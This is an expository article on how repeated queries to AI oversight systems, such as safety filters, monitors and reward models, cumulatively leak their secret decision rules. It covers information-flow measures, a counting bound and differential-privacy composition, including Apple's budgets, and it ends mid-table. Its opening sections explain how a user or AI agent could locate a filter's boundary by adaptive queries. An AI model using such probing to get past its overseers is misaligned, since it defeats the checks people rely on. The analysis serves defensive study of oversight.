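# Cumulative leakage across repeated queries to an AI oversight system

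## What an overseer's answers give away and how the loss is counted

An AI oversight system, or overseer, is a system whose answers judge or restrict an AI or the people who use it. Examples include a monitor that flags suspicious actions by an AI agent, a safety filter in front of a chatbot, a hidden test that a model must pass before release, and a reward model, which scores a model's outputs during training. Operators usually keep part of an overseer secret, because anyone who knows what it checks can look for something it does not check. But its answers must depend on the secret part to be useful, so each one reveals something about that part. Whoever receives an answer can use it to choose the next query, so a guarantee that one answer reveals very little may not hold over thousands of answers.

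Computer security researchers faced this problem well before language models. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the example of a password checker, which has to reject wrong passwords even though each rejection rules out a possible password. The classic requirement, noninterference, forbids public outputs to depend on secret inputs. A password checker cannot meet it, and neither can an election, because the public tally depends on the secret votes. Researchers therefore began to measure how much a system reveals, so that they could tolerate small leaks. Smith adds that a measurement in bits is useful only if it helps to bound what an adversary can do.

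The running example is a simple filter that reads every message sent to a language model and answers "allowed" or "blocked". The secret is its decision boundary, the rule that separates the messages it allows from those it blocks. The asker may be a user who wants prohibited instructions, a tester with permission to probe the filter, or an AI agent whose outputs pass through it. The leakage is counted the same way whatever the asker's motive, because a developer who only wants fewer false alarms learns as much from a given set of answers as an attacker does.

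### How answers return

An answer can influence later queries in three ways. In the simplest case, the same party asks again, for example when a user sees a message blocked, rewords it and resends it. Choosing each query based on earlier answers is called adaptive querying.

Parties can also share what they learn, so a cap on queries per account does not limit how much a group can find out. If a hundred users each send ten messages and post the results on a forum, every reader has access to a thousand answers, although the filter's operator sees no account with more than ten.

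The third route doesn't require anyone to read the answers. A developer may train a model with a penalty for each blocked output, or keep whichever of several versions triggers the fewest blocks. Either way, the answers shape the model that produces the next round of queries.

These habits are familiar from ordinary statistics. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe analysts who form new hypotheses after seeing earlier results, tune parameters on those results, and share and reuse datasets. The paper models this process as a chain of steps, each of which receives the same fixed data and the outputs of all earlier steps. A method that is reliable on fresh data can lose its guarantee in such a chain, because the earlier outputs already depend on the data.

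### Transcripts, bits and channels

The transcript is the full sequence of queries and answers so far, including the answers received by everyone who pools them. A yes/no answer reveals at most one bit. If the asking party follows a fixed strategy, the answers determine the queries, so k yes/no answers can produce at most 2^k different transcripts. The count includes everything the party receives. A filter that returns a risk score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers, so each answer reveals up to about 6.7 bits, and a response time that varies with the rule adds more.

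Leakage is the amount by which the answers improve someone's knowledge of the secret. The usual way to measure it starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a secret X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Mutual information is the entropy of the secret before the answers minus the average entropy that remains after them. Smith summarizes this as "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty". *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) describes mutual information as the average number of yes/no questions that an adversary no longer has to ask. In Smith's simplest example, a program takes a random 32-bit number and publishes its last five bits. The initial uncertainty is 32 bits, the program leaks 5, and 27 remain.

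By this measure, the filter leaks at most one bit per answer on average, and often far less. The average reaches a full bit only if the asker considers "allowed" and "blocked" equally likely beforehand. If the asker expects a block once in a hundred messages, the average answer carries about 0.08 bits. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) treats a computing system as a communication channel, with the secret as its input and the observation as its output. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any probability distribution over secrets can produce, so it limits the average leak whatever the adversary believes at the start. For a yes/no filter, the capacity cannot exceed one bit per answer.

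How quickly the bits add up depends on the queries. Suppose the secret is a cut-off at one of about a million (2^20) equally likely positions on a scale of severity, and a party can write messages of any chosen severity. It sends a message from the middle of the scale and learns which half contains the cut-off. By halving the remaining range with each query, it finds the exact cut-off after 20 answers. Suppose instead that the secret is one override phrase out of the same number of candidates, and that the filter allows only a message with the right phrase. Each wrong guess rules out only one candidate. Smith points out that k such guesses can lead to only k + 1 distinguishable outcomes, against 2^k for the halving strategy. After 20 tries and one final guess, the party has the phrase with a probability of 21 in a million, about one in 50,000. Yet by Smith's proposed measure, a single query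 of either kind leaks one bit, which he raises as a worry about how single-query figures combine.

### The counting bound

There is a limit that holds for every strategy. Suppose that a party sends queries to the filter, receives k yes/no answers and then acts. Let q be the probability that it succeeds, where success may mean anything: a prohibited message gets through, say, or the party names the override phrase. Let p be the best probability of success for a party that can take all the same actions but sees none of the answers. The counting bound is

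q ≤ 2^k × p.

The proof uses a blind imitator that guesses the k answers in advance by tossing k coins. It sends the informed party's first query, treats the first coin as the reply, chooses the second query as the informed party would, and continues in this way to the final action. Whatever the secret is, there is a 2^−k probability that the coins match all the answers the informed party would have received. When they match, the two runs are identical, and the imitator succeeds if the informed party would have. The imitator therefore succeeds with probability at least 2^−k × q. Since it is blind, this probability is at most p, so q is at most 2^k × p.

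Dwork and colleagues reach the same result by adding probabilities. For each fixed transcript, the action that follows it succeeds with probability at most p over the random choice of the secret. There are at most 2^k transcripts, so summing over them shows that the action succeeds after the transcript that actually occurs with probability at most 2^k × p. Their theorem holds for any distribution of the secret and for answers of any size. For larger answers, the multiplier is the product of the numbers of possible answers at each step.

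Some figures give a sense of scale. If the blind chance is one in a billion:

| Feedback | Multiplier | Bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yes/no answers | about 1,000 | one in a million |
| 20 yes/no answers | about 1 million | one in a thousand |
| 30 yes/no answers | about 1.07 billion | no guarantee |
| 4 scores from 0 to 100 | about 104 million | one in ten |
| 5 scores from 0 to 100 | about 10.5 billion | no guarantee |

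No tighter bound holds in general. A party searching for a hidden cut-off among 2^30 positions has a blind chance of 2^−30, and 30 answers that each halve the range bring it to certainty. In particular arrangements, though, an operator can get a much tighter bound by counting possible transcripts instead of answers. Suppose the filter suspends an account at its second blocked message and allows it at most 1,000 messages. There is then one possible transcript with no block, 1,000 with a single block, and 499,500 that end at a second block, or about half a million in all (19 bits). If the blind chance is one in a billion, the bound is only one in two thousand even after a thousand queries. This protection is weak against the second of the three routes, because two accounts that pool their answers have 38 bits between them, enough that the bound no longer rules out certain success.

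The same counting bound applies to the third route. Suppose a model's training depends on the secret only through k yes/no answers. Once the other data and the random choices in training are fixed, even a model with billions of weights can end up with at most 2^k different sets of weights, one for each set of answers. The bound therefore limits how well the model can be adapted to the secret. In practice this limit offers little protection, because training runs use far more than 30 answers.

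The bound also depends on p, which an operator has to estimate carefully. A blind chance of one in a billion is reasonable for a random password but may be far too optimistic for a filter that judges free text. If one prohibited message in a hundred slips through unaided, seven answers are enough to use up the whole margin. An operator who believes the true rate is one in a billion cannot easily check it, since that would take billions of trials.

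### Why a few bits can have large effects

A multiplier of 2^k conflicts with the common intuition that one bit of observation gives about one bit of control. The intuition is right, however, when control is measured by entropy reduction. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that acts on a physical system to reduce its entropy, that is, to make its state more predictable. They prove that a controller that observes the system can remove at most I bits more entropy than the best controller that doesn't, where I is the mutual information between the controller and the system.

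In the simplest example, the system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, the controller can't make the result more predictable without observing the state. If it does observe the state, it can flip only the 1s, so the system always ends in state 0. Observing one bit lets the controller remove one bit of uncertainty.

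The theorem limits how far an observer can narrow the range of outcomes. It does not limit how much a party can do once it has the right piece of knowledge. Consider a channel that carries a million bits per use but stands behind a random 50-bit password. The sender submits a guess at the password along with each message, and if the guess is wrong the receiver gets only zeros. A sender who does not know the password guesses it with probability 2^−50, and so transmits about a billionth of a bit per use on average. A sender who knows it transmits a million bits. Fifty bits of knowledge have added almost a million bits of throughput. As a ratio, the gain is a factor of 2^50, which is exactly what the counting bound permits for 50 bits of feedback. (The imitator's argument works for average payoffs as well as for chances of success, provided that no payoff is negative.)

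The lock is arguably an artificial example for physics, but a safety filter looks much more like the lock than like Touchette and Lloyd's systems. The lock's builder designed it so that a short password has a large effect, and the sender must also know how the channel works and have something to send. Most physical systems don't work this way. A safety filter, however, stands in front of a model that can already write the prohibited text. The few bits that locate a gap in the filter may give access to everything the model can do, so a small leak in bits is no evidence of a small harm.

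### Averages and worst cases

The counting bound depends on the number of possible transcripts. Mutual information is an average over transcripts, and it supports much weaker conclusions. Dwork and colleagues remark that with k bits of mutual information, the probability of success can still be as high as k/(2 log₂(1/δ)), where δ is the probability of success if the answers were unrelated to the secret. If δ is one in a billion and k = 1, that is about one in sixty, whereas a one-bit transcript limits the probability to two in a billion.

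The gap comes from rare disclosures. A system that reveals a 30-bit secret in full once in sixty times, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks half a bit on average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that the average became the standard measure because Shannon's theory concerns the limit of many uses of a channel, where averages matter. An adversary, however, may see only one output or a handful, and needs only one of them to be disastrous.

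Smith makes the point with two short programs that each take a random 64-bit secret. The first outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the secret's last nine bits.

| | Sometimes publishes everything | Always publishes nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret afterwards | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^55 |
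| Min-entropy leakage (Smith) | about 61 bits | 9 bits |
| Max-information (Dwork and colleagues) | 64 bits | 9 bits |

By mutual information the second program is slightly worse, even though it leaves the secret practically safe and the first reveals it one time in eight. Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, is based on the chance of guessing the secret in one try. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises that chance on average. For a deterministic program and a secret whose values are all equally likely, it equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so it matches the count used in the counting bound.

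Max-information is stricter still. It is the smallest k such that no output makes any value of the secret more than 2^k times as probable as it was before. A lucky password guess therefore counts in full, however rare it is. Dwork and colleagues also use an approximate version that ignores events with a small total probability, which is usually more practical.

An adversary may want only part of the secret, such as whether a filter checks for a certain topic. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) covers this case with a measure called maximal leakage, the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret, including things the designer never thought of. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* describes a related result by Alvim and colleagues, who give the adversary a payoff between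 0 and 1 for each guess instead of counting it as simply right or wrong. No choice of payoffs makes the worst-case leakage greater than it is under the min-entropy measure.

Smith concedes that no single figure settles every case. He compares the first program above with one that always publishes all but the last three bits of the secret, and min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for both. If the adversary may try several times, the new program is clearly worse, because eight guesses are enough to find the secret. If a wrong guess raises an alarm, the first program may be worse, because the adversary can tell from the output whether the secret has been revealed and can wait to guess until it has. The second situation applies to an overseer that bans users after a failed attempt. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* notes that min-entropy measures largely disregard the less likely values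 of a secret, and that other measures may better suit an adversary with many guesses.

### Harmless answers that disclose everything together

Even a worst-case figure can mislead if it describes each answer separately. Suppose a system holds the four-bit secret 1011. It answers the first query with a random key, say 0110. It answers the second with 1101, which it gets by comparing the secret with the key and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret, because each is equally likely to be any four-bit string, whatever the secret is. Each answer therefore has zero mutual information with the secret, and zero leakage by all the stricter measures too. But anyone who has both answers can apply the same rule to them and recover 1011.

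A yes/no filter can leak a secret one bit at a time through pairs of answers that reveal nothing individually. It tosses a fair coin to decide its answer to one message, then gives the same answer to the next message if the secret bit is 0 and the opposite answer if it is 1. Each answer alone looks random, but comparing the two reveals the bit. The leak occurs because both answers depend on the same coin toss. If the filter tossed a fresh coin for every answer, the mutual information between the secret and all the answers to a fixed list of queries would be at most the sum of the mutual information between the secret and each answer.

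The example is consistent with the counting bound, since eight bits of transcript allow far more than the disclosure of four. But it shows that a transcript can reveal something even when each answer alone reveals nothing. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) gives a condition for adding up the leakage of separate answers. If the first answer has a maximal leakage of at most k₁, and the second has at most k₂ for every possible value of the first, then the two together leak at most k₁ + k₂. The example breaks this condition because the second answer leaks all four bits to someone who already holds the key. Dwork and colleagues prove a similar rule for max-information. The proof for maximal leakage relies on the measure depending only on which secrets are possible, not on how probable each one is. This matters because an adversary's beliefs shift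 after every answer, so a limit that held only for the initial beliefs could fail after the first one.

Adaptive querying matters less when few distinct queries are available. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) shows that a list of queries fixed in advance can achieve as much as any finite adaptive strategy if the list can be longer by a factor of up to the number of distinct queries available. Someone checking a system that permits only ten distinct queries can therefore test fixed lists and lose little. For the hidden cut-off, the factor is much larger, and matching 20 adaptive queries takes about a million fixed ones. A filter that accepts free text has more possible queries than anyone could list, so tests with a fixed set of messages reveal little about what an adapting party could extract. A useful per-query guarantee for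 such a filter has to hold whatever the earlier answers were. Differential privacy, a guarantee from research on confidential databases, treats a sequence of queries this way.

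## Repeated questions to a confidential database

Hospitals, employers and census offices want to answer questions about records that they must keep confidential. Releasing only totals is an obvious safeguard, but it can still reveal information about individuals. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health care and knows how many of its staff are receiving cancer treatment. The number alone reveals nothing about any one employee, but if it rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving treatment.

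The subtraction works because the counts are exact, but adding a small error to each count is not adequate protection. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that anyone who receives enough answers of sufficient accuracy can rebuild most of the database.

### Rebuilding a database from inexact counts

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes a database that holds records on n people. Each record contains details that the attacker already knows, such as age and sex, and one secret bit, such as whether the person has a certain illness. The attacker can't ask about anyone by name, but can ask how many people with certain known details have the illness.

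A case with four patients shows how inexact answers can combine. Ann and Bob are over 60, while Cat and Dan are younger. The database rounds every count down to an even number, so a question that picks out a single patient always gets the answer 0. The attacker asks how many patients over 60 are ill and receives 2, so Ann and Bob are both ill. The answer for the two women, Ann and Cat, is 0. It could stand for a true count of 0 or 1, but the attacker already knows that Ann is ill, so Cat must be healthy. The answer for the two men is 2, so Dan is ill as well. Three rounded answers have revealed all four secret bits. (The attacker was lucky here. If nobody had been ill, every answer would have been 0 and several possibilities would have remained.)

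Dinur and Nissim's first attack requires neither luck nor knowledge of how the errors arise. Suppose there are 20 patients and each answer is wrong by at most 1, or 5% of the number of patients. The attacker asks about every possible group of patients, which takes about a million questions, and then looks for any list of ill patients that fits every answer to within 1. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits.

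A list that wrongly leaves out three ill patients does not fit the answers. One of the million questions was about exactly those three. The true count was 3, so the answer was at least 2. If the list were correct, the count would have been 0 and the answer at most 1. The same argument excludes any list that wrongly includes three healthy patients. A list that fits therefore leaves out at most two ill patients and includes at most two healthy ones, so it is right about at least 16 of the 20. In general, if each answer is off by at most αn, the attacker's list is wrong about at most 4αn people.

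Asking about every group takes 2^n questions, which is infeasible for all but very small databases. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and it finds a good list with linear programming, a standard, fast optimisation method. But it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below √n, because random questions are less sensitive to mistakes in the list. If a list is wrong about m people, a random question covers only some of them, and wrong inclusions can cancel wrong omissions, so the list's predicted count may differ from the true count by only about √m. Errors of size E in the answers can therefore leave up to roughly E² mistakes undetected. For a database of 10,000 people, the attack works if the errors are well below 100 people, or 1%.

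The attacks can also work when many of the answers have large errors. According to Cohen and colleagues, the slow attack succeeds even if only 51% of the answers have small errors, and a fast one needs 75%. Some of these researchers also successfully attacked Diffix, a family of commercial systems whose designers had tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. Dwork and Roth (2014) conclude more generally in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy.

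Larger errors can stop these attacks and still leave some people unprotected. Suppose the operator picks half of the records at random, computes every answer from that half and doubles the result. The errors are then around √n or somewhat larger, and nobody can rebuild the whole database, because half of it has no effect on the answers. But the answers may reveal everything about the people in the chosen half. As Cohen and colleagues put it, "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy". An operator who wants to protect everyone needs a guarantee that applies to each person separately.

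### A guarantee for each record

Differential privacy is such a guarantee. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomized method M of answering questions is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Whatever someone concludes from an answer, they would have been almost as likely to receive that answer if Ann's record had been different or missing. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, any given answer is at most about 10.5% more likely with her record than without it.

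*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) treats the definition of differential privacy as a limit on a statistical test. Suppose an attacker tries to tell from the output whether Ann is in the database, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the attacker detects her presence at most 5.5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. With ε = 3, the limit rises to about 95%, which offers her little protection.

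The allowance δ covers rare events in which the loss may be much larger than ε. It has to be very small, because a system that publishes the entire database once in a million runs satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. Steinke suggests keeping δ at or below 0.000001, with ε around 1.

The standard way to answer a counting question is to add noise from a Laplace distribution. The density of the noise at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|), so it peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Changing one record changes the true count by at most 1, so it shifts the distribution of answers by at most 1. This changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. With ε = 0.1, the noise averages 10 people in size and exceeds 30 about 5% of the time, which is enough to hide a change of one but matters little for a count in the thousands.

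### How the losses add up

Privacy loss measures a record's effect on a given output. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability with the record to its probability without it. If δ = 0, the loss from one answer lies between −ε and ε. A positive loss is evidence that the record is present, and a negative loss that it is absent.

For k answers with independent noise, the probabilities multiply, so the losses add up to at most kε. This is basic composition. It also holds when the δ values are not zero, and they add up too. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 10 for a hundred answers and 1,000 for ten thousand.

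Basic composition can't be improved if the limit must hold for every possible output. But Steinke points out that the worst outputs are extremely rare. Suppose Ann's record adds 1 to each of 100 counts. The total loss reaches its maximum only if all 100 noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2^−100. Usually some answers are evidence that her record is in the database and others are evidence that it isn't, and much of this evidence cancels out.

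Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, used this cancellation to prove a better rule, advanced composition. For any small δ′ that the operator chooses, k answers that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private have a total privacy loss parameter of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

with a total allowance of kδ + δ′. The two terms describe a random walk. Each answer moves the total loss up or down by at most ε, with a slight upward drift. At ε = 0.1 the average loss is at most about 0.005 per answer, far below the maximum of 0.1. The second term covers the drift. The first covers random fluctuations, which grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and δ′ is the probability that they exceed this margin.

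The table gives the total ε for answers with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, where δ′ = 0.00001.

| Rule | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 1,000 |
| Advanced composition | 5.9 | 153 |
| Advanced composition with a tighter drift term | 5.3 | 98 |
| Exact optimum (Kairouz and colleagues) | 4.3 | 92 |

The tighter drift term replaces e^ε − 1 with (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about half as large. Kairouz and colleagues determined the best possible guarantee exactly. They showed that the worst case is a mechanism called randomized response, which reports a secret bit truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 0.1, it reports the truth 52.5% of the time. No other mechanism with the same per-use guarantee loses more privacy over k uses, so their figure cannot be improved unless the operator knows more about the mechanism.

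An operator sometimes knows that a single mechanism satisfies several pairs of ε and δ at once, for example a strict ε with a larger δ and a looser ε with a δ of zero. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, derived the exact total leakage for such mechanisms. In their example, the earlier bounds are close to the exact answer for 3 uses but much too high for 20. They also give an algorithm for sequences in which some answers have one value of ε and the rest another, as happens when an operator changes the rules partway through.

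These differences matter because the total appears in an exponent. A total of 10 allows an output to be about 22,000 times as likely with a record as without it, while a total of 5.9 allows a factor of a few hundred. However, at ε = 0.1, advanced composition gives a larger total than basic composition for fewer than 29 answers. Beyond roughly 2,100 answers, the drift is the larger term, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers.

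None of the totals for 10,000 answers offers any real protection. To keep the total ε at 1, an operator has to make each answer noisier. Under basic composition, each answer can have an ε of only 0.0001, so the noise averages about 10,000 people. Under advanced composition, each can have an ε of about 0.002, and the noise averages about 500. If the database holds 10,000 people, the answers under basic composition are useless, while those under advanced composition are still informative about large groups.

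When the number of questions is proportional to the number of people, n, advanced composition requires noise that grows roughly as √n. Dinur and Nissim's fast reconstruction attack fails once the errors are well above √n. An operator therefore can't safely answer that many random questions with much less noise than differential privacy requires, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

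Both composition rules hold even when the questions depend on earlier answers. Kairouz and colleagues describe the proof setting as a game that Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan introduced. Before the game begins, someone sets a hidden bit b to 0 or 1. In each round, the adversary chooses two neighbouring databases, a question and a differentially private mechanism with the agreed ε and δ. The mechanism answers from the first database if b is 0 and from the second if b is 1. The adversary sees each answer before the next round and tries to work out b from the transcript. The composition rules limit how much the probability of any transcript can differ between the two cases.

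The limit holds because the guarantee for each answer covers every pair of neighbours, including pairs the adversary chose knowing all the earlier answers. The loss in each round therefore stays within the agreed range, whatever happened before. The filter with shared coin tosses failed to meet this condition. Adaptive querying does not make the worst case worse, because Kairouz and colleagues reach their exact limit with a sequence of mechanisms that ignores earlier answers.

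The adversary can replace the databases in every round. Real databases change too, partly because of the answers people have received from them. Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of flu cases, a newspaper reports it, and worried readers come in for tests. The hospital's next database then depends on its last answer, and so does the newspaper's next question. The proof covers this feedback because the adversary can build both versions of the next database from the earlier answers. It also covers users who pool their answers and developers who train a model on them, provided that the total includes every answer.

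The proof requires that the two versions still differ in only one record. This holds if Ann's record influences later events only through the noisy answers. If she infects her colleagues with flu, the databases with and without her differ in several records, and the guarantee for a single record no longer covers the whole difference.

Each answer also needs fresh noise. Suppose the hospital counts the flu patients in one ward, then counts those in the same ward except for Ann, and adds the same noise value to both counts. Each answer alone satisfies the definition, but an attacker who subtracts the second from the first cancels the noise and gets exactly Ann's secret bit. With independent noise, the difference is too noisy to reveal much about her.

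If the system adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat a question and average the answers. At ε = 0.1, the average of 10,000 answers to the same counting question typically lies within about 0.14 of the true count, close enough to round to the exact number. This failure is consistent with composition, which gives a total ε far too high for meaningful privacy. An operator can prevent the averaging by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the question is repeated. Reusing the answer adds no privacy loss, because a calculation that uses only an earlier output cannot increase it. But this works only if the system recognises the repetition. An attacker can rephrase the question, or ask for the total count and the count outside the group, then subtract.

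### When the budget itself depends on the answers

An operator usually sets a privacy budget, a cap on the total ε of all answers. The rules so far assume that the number of answers and the ε of each are fixed in advance, and that only the questions may vary. People exploring data rarely work this way. They stop when they find something interesting, or ask for a more precise answer when a rough one looks promising. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking questions until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. No fixed total ε applies to this procedure, since it might run for any length of time.

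Rogers and colleagues proved that basic composition is valid when applied after the analyst stops, to the answers she received, because the sum of the ε values limits the loss on every possible path. Advanced composition can fail when applied this way. Its margin for fluctuations is large enough for a random walk observed at a time fixed in advance, but an adversary can watch the walk and stop when the loss is unusually high. Over a long enough sequence, the probability of such a moment becomes much greater than δ′.

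Rogers and colleagues therefore defined two tools. A privacy filter enforces a budget chosen at the start. Before each answer, it checks the ε values so far, including the one just requested, and either continues or halts. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and instead reports a running upper limit on the loss. With high probability, all of its readings must be correct, however the analyst chooses the next step or when to stop.

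An odometer is harder to build than a filter because it has to be right at every scale of loss at once, while a filter only has to guard against crossing one limit. Rogers and colleagues built an odometer by dividing the possible scales into a series of doublings and giving each an equal share of the allowed failure probability. For a database of a million people, there are about 40 doublings. They also proved that some extra margin is unavoidable. A filter's margin contains the factor √ln(1/δ), and the corresponding factor for an odometer must be at least √ln(ln(n)/δ), up to constants.

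This gap matters more in theory than in practice. For a million people and δ = 0.00001, the second factor is only about 11% larger than the first. Rogers and colleagues note that operators normally choose a δ much smaller than 1/n, and that the gap then disappears as n grows. The constants in their filter were a bigger practical problem. To permit 100 answers at ε = 0.1, the filter needs a budget of about 8, whereas ordinary advanced composition with the tighter drift term gives 5.3.

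Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed this excess. Their filter tracks the sum of the squares of the ε values instead of the number of answers, and allows another answer as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) Σε²) + ½Σε²

stays within the budget. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 the sum of squares is 1 and the total is again 5.3, so the freedom to choose each ε along the way costs essentially nothing. An analyst who has used 50 such answers has spent half of the sum. She can then decide, in view of what she has learned, to spend the rest on 50 more answers of the same quality or on 5,000 answers at ε = 0.01. Whitehouse and colleagues also built better odometers. One can be as tight as advanced composition at a moment chosen in advance, and others come within a very slowly growing factor of it at all times.

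Operators can use filters and odometers to track how much of a budget remains, but they have to decide for themselves how large the budget should be, as Apple and the US Census Bureau did.

### Related values, related people and shared facts

All these totals measure the effect of changing one record while the others stay the same. They can be misleading if an operator counts related pieces of data as separate. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that send a user's medical data to outside services. Existing privacy tools for such agents add noise to each value separately as the agent sends it. They use metric differential privacy, a variant in which the permitted factor grows with the distance between two possible values, so 90 is hard to distinguish from 91 but easier to distinguish from 150.

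A service may ask for a patient's height and weight and then for the body mass index, which depends on both. Each noisy release gives the service more evidence about the same underlying values. A derived value can also reveal more than its nominal ε would indicate. If x lies between 1 and 100, for example, the noise on 1/x is scaled to the range of 1/x, but near x = 1 a small change in x moves 1/x across a large part of that range. Anshumaan and colleagues calculate that the effective ε for x can then be about 100 times the nominal one. Composition still holds if the privacy loss is counted for the underlying values rather than separately for each released number.

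They measured the leakage with eight clinical formulas and data from a US health survey, using 200 patients per formula. In one test, the attacker asked repeatedly for the same measurement at ε = 0.1 and computed the most likely true value. With fresh noise each time, the attacker's average error fell from 16.5% after one query to 5.9% after 16. In each case, a final request for all the measurements gave the attacker one more noisy value. When the agent added noise once and repeated the stored result, the error stayed at 22.4%.

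The proposed defence, RootGuard, extends this idea to derived values. It adds noise once to each underlying measurement and calculates everything else from the noisy versions. The agent therefore consults the true data only once per measurement, so this does not conflict with the need for fresh noise. RootGuard also made the diagnoses more accurate for the same total budget, because the agent did not spread the budget over redundant releases. At ε = 0.1 per query and a moderate number of queries, the average error in the clinical formulas was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% with separate noise. Tests with a real language model agent gave similar results.

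RootGuard has to know which values are the underlying ones, and Anshumaan and colleagues assume that another program identifies them perfectly. They also tested only numerical data from one user at a time. Relations between people create a separate problem. If five members of a household always catch the same infection, one case can change a count by 5, and noise designed to hide a change of 1 protects the household much less. An operator can treat the household as a single record, which multiplies the effective ε by up to five, but someone has to know or guess who is related to whom. Anshumaan and colleagues list several frameworks, including Pufferfish, that adjust the noise to statistical relations between records, but the protection they give depends on describing those relations correctly.

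Differential privacy does not hide facts that depend on a large number of records. If noisy answers show that most workers at a certain factory have damaged lungs, an insurer can draw conclusions about a worker whose record was never in the database. The definition counts no privacy loss for this worker, because the answers did not depend on his record. This is deliberate, since the purpose of answering questions about a database is usually to reveal such patterns. The same property makes differential privacy useful for protecting hidden test sets from overuse.

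For an AI overseer, however, the information that needs protecting may be the overall pattern in the data. Suppose a developer trains a safety filter on 10,000 confidential examples of prohibited messages. Differential privacy can ensure that the filter's answers reveal little about any one example. But it doesn't hide the decision boundary, which depends on all the examples together, so a user can still locate the boundary by sending messages and seeing which ones get through.

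To hide the boundary itself, the developer would have to treat the entire boundary as one record, making every answer almost equally likely under any other boundary. At ε = 0.1 per answer, a filter that blocked prohibited messages 52.5% of the time would also have to block harmless ones at least 47.5% of the time.

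## Privacy budgets in use at Apple and the US Census Bureau

An operator is supposed to stop answering queries when its privacy budget runs out, but many operators want to continue. A phone maker wants to know which emoji are popular each year, and a statistics office has to publish new tables. When the budget runs out, the operator can end the service, refuse the most revealing queries, start a new budget, or repeat earlier answers with the same noise. Apple chose to start a new budget every day.

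### Apple's daily budget

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some usage data under local differential privacy. Each phone or computer adds noise to its data before sending it, so no trusted operator holds the true records, and the guarantee protects users from Apple itself. Here Apple asks the questions, and the reports from each device are the answers.

Apple did not publish the value of ε at first. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out from the software on a Mac. They decompiled the code, traced it in a debugger, and read the configuration files and the database that stores the remaining budget. They also typed emoji and invented words, then checked which records went into the reports to Apple.

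Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, which is within the usual range. But the software could send several records a day, and it added to the budget every 24 hours. For the four kinds of data Apple had announced, the permitted privacy loss totaled 16 a day. One of the four, links into apps, did not yet work on the Mac, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. The maximum on an iPhone was 14. Unused budget rolled over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could later send 20 emoji records.

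At an ε of 16 a day, the total privacy loss after a year is 5,840. Emoji alone account for 365, which advanced composition reduces only to about 260. Totals this large provide no meaningful privacy guarantee. If a phone reports the same yes/no fact every day by randomized response, with an ε of 1 and fresh noise each time, each report is true 73% of the time, so a single report leaves doubt about the fact. After 31 days, the majority answer is wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

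Apple disputed the researchers' total. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*, the company objected to adding up ε across different kinds of data and pointed out that users opt in, that it limits storage, and that it does not keep IP addresses. The objection to adding has some merit, because emoji and health records may reveal different things about a person, but it doesn't apply to the yearly total for emoji alone. Access Now, a digital rights group, argues that a budget has to be permanent to mean anything, and notes that Apple's later white paper does not refute the finding that the loss grows without limit.

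Apple has since published its settings in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, written for iOS 11 and macOS High Sierra. The document gives an ε for each "donation" and a daily limit on donations. The table shows the product of the two.

| Kind of data | ε per day found by Tang and colleagues | ε per day in Apple's overview |
|---|---|---|
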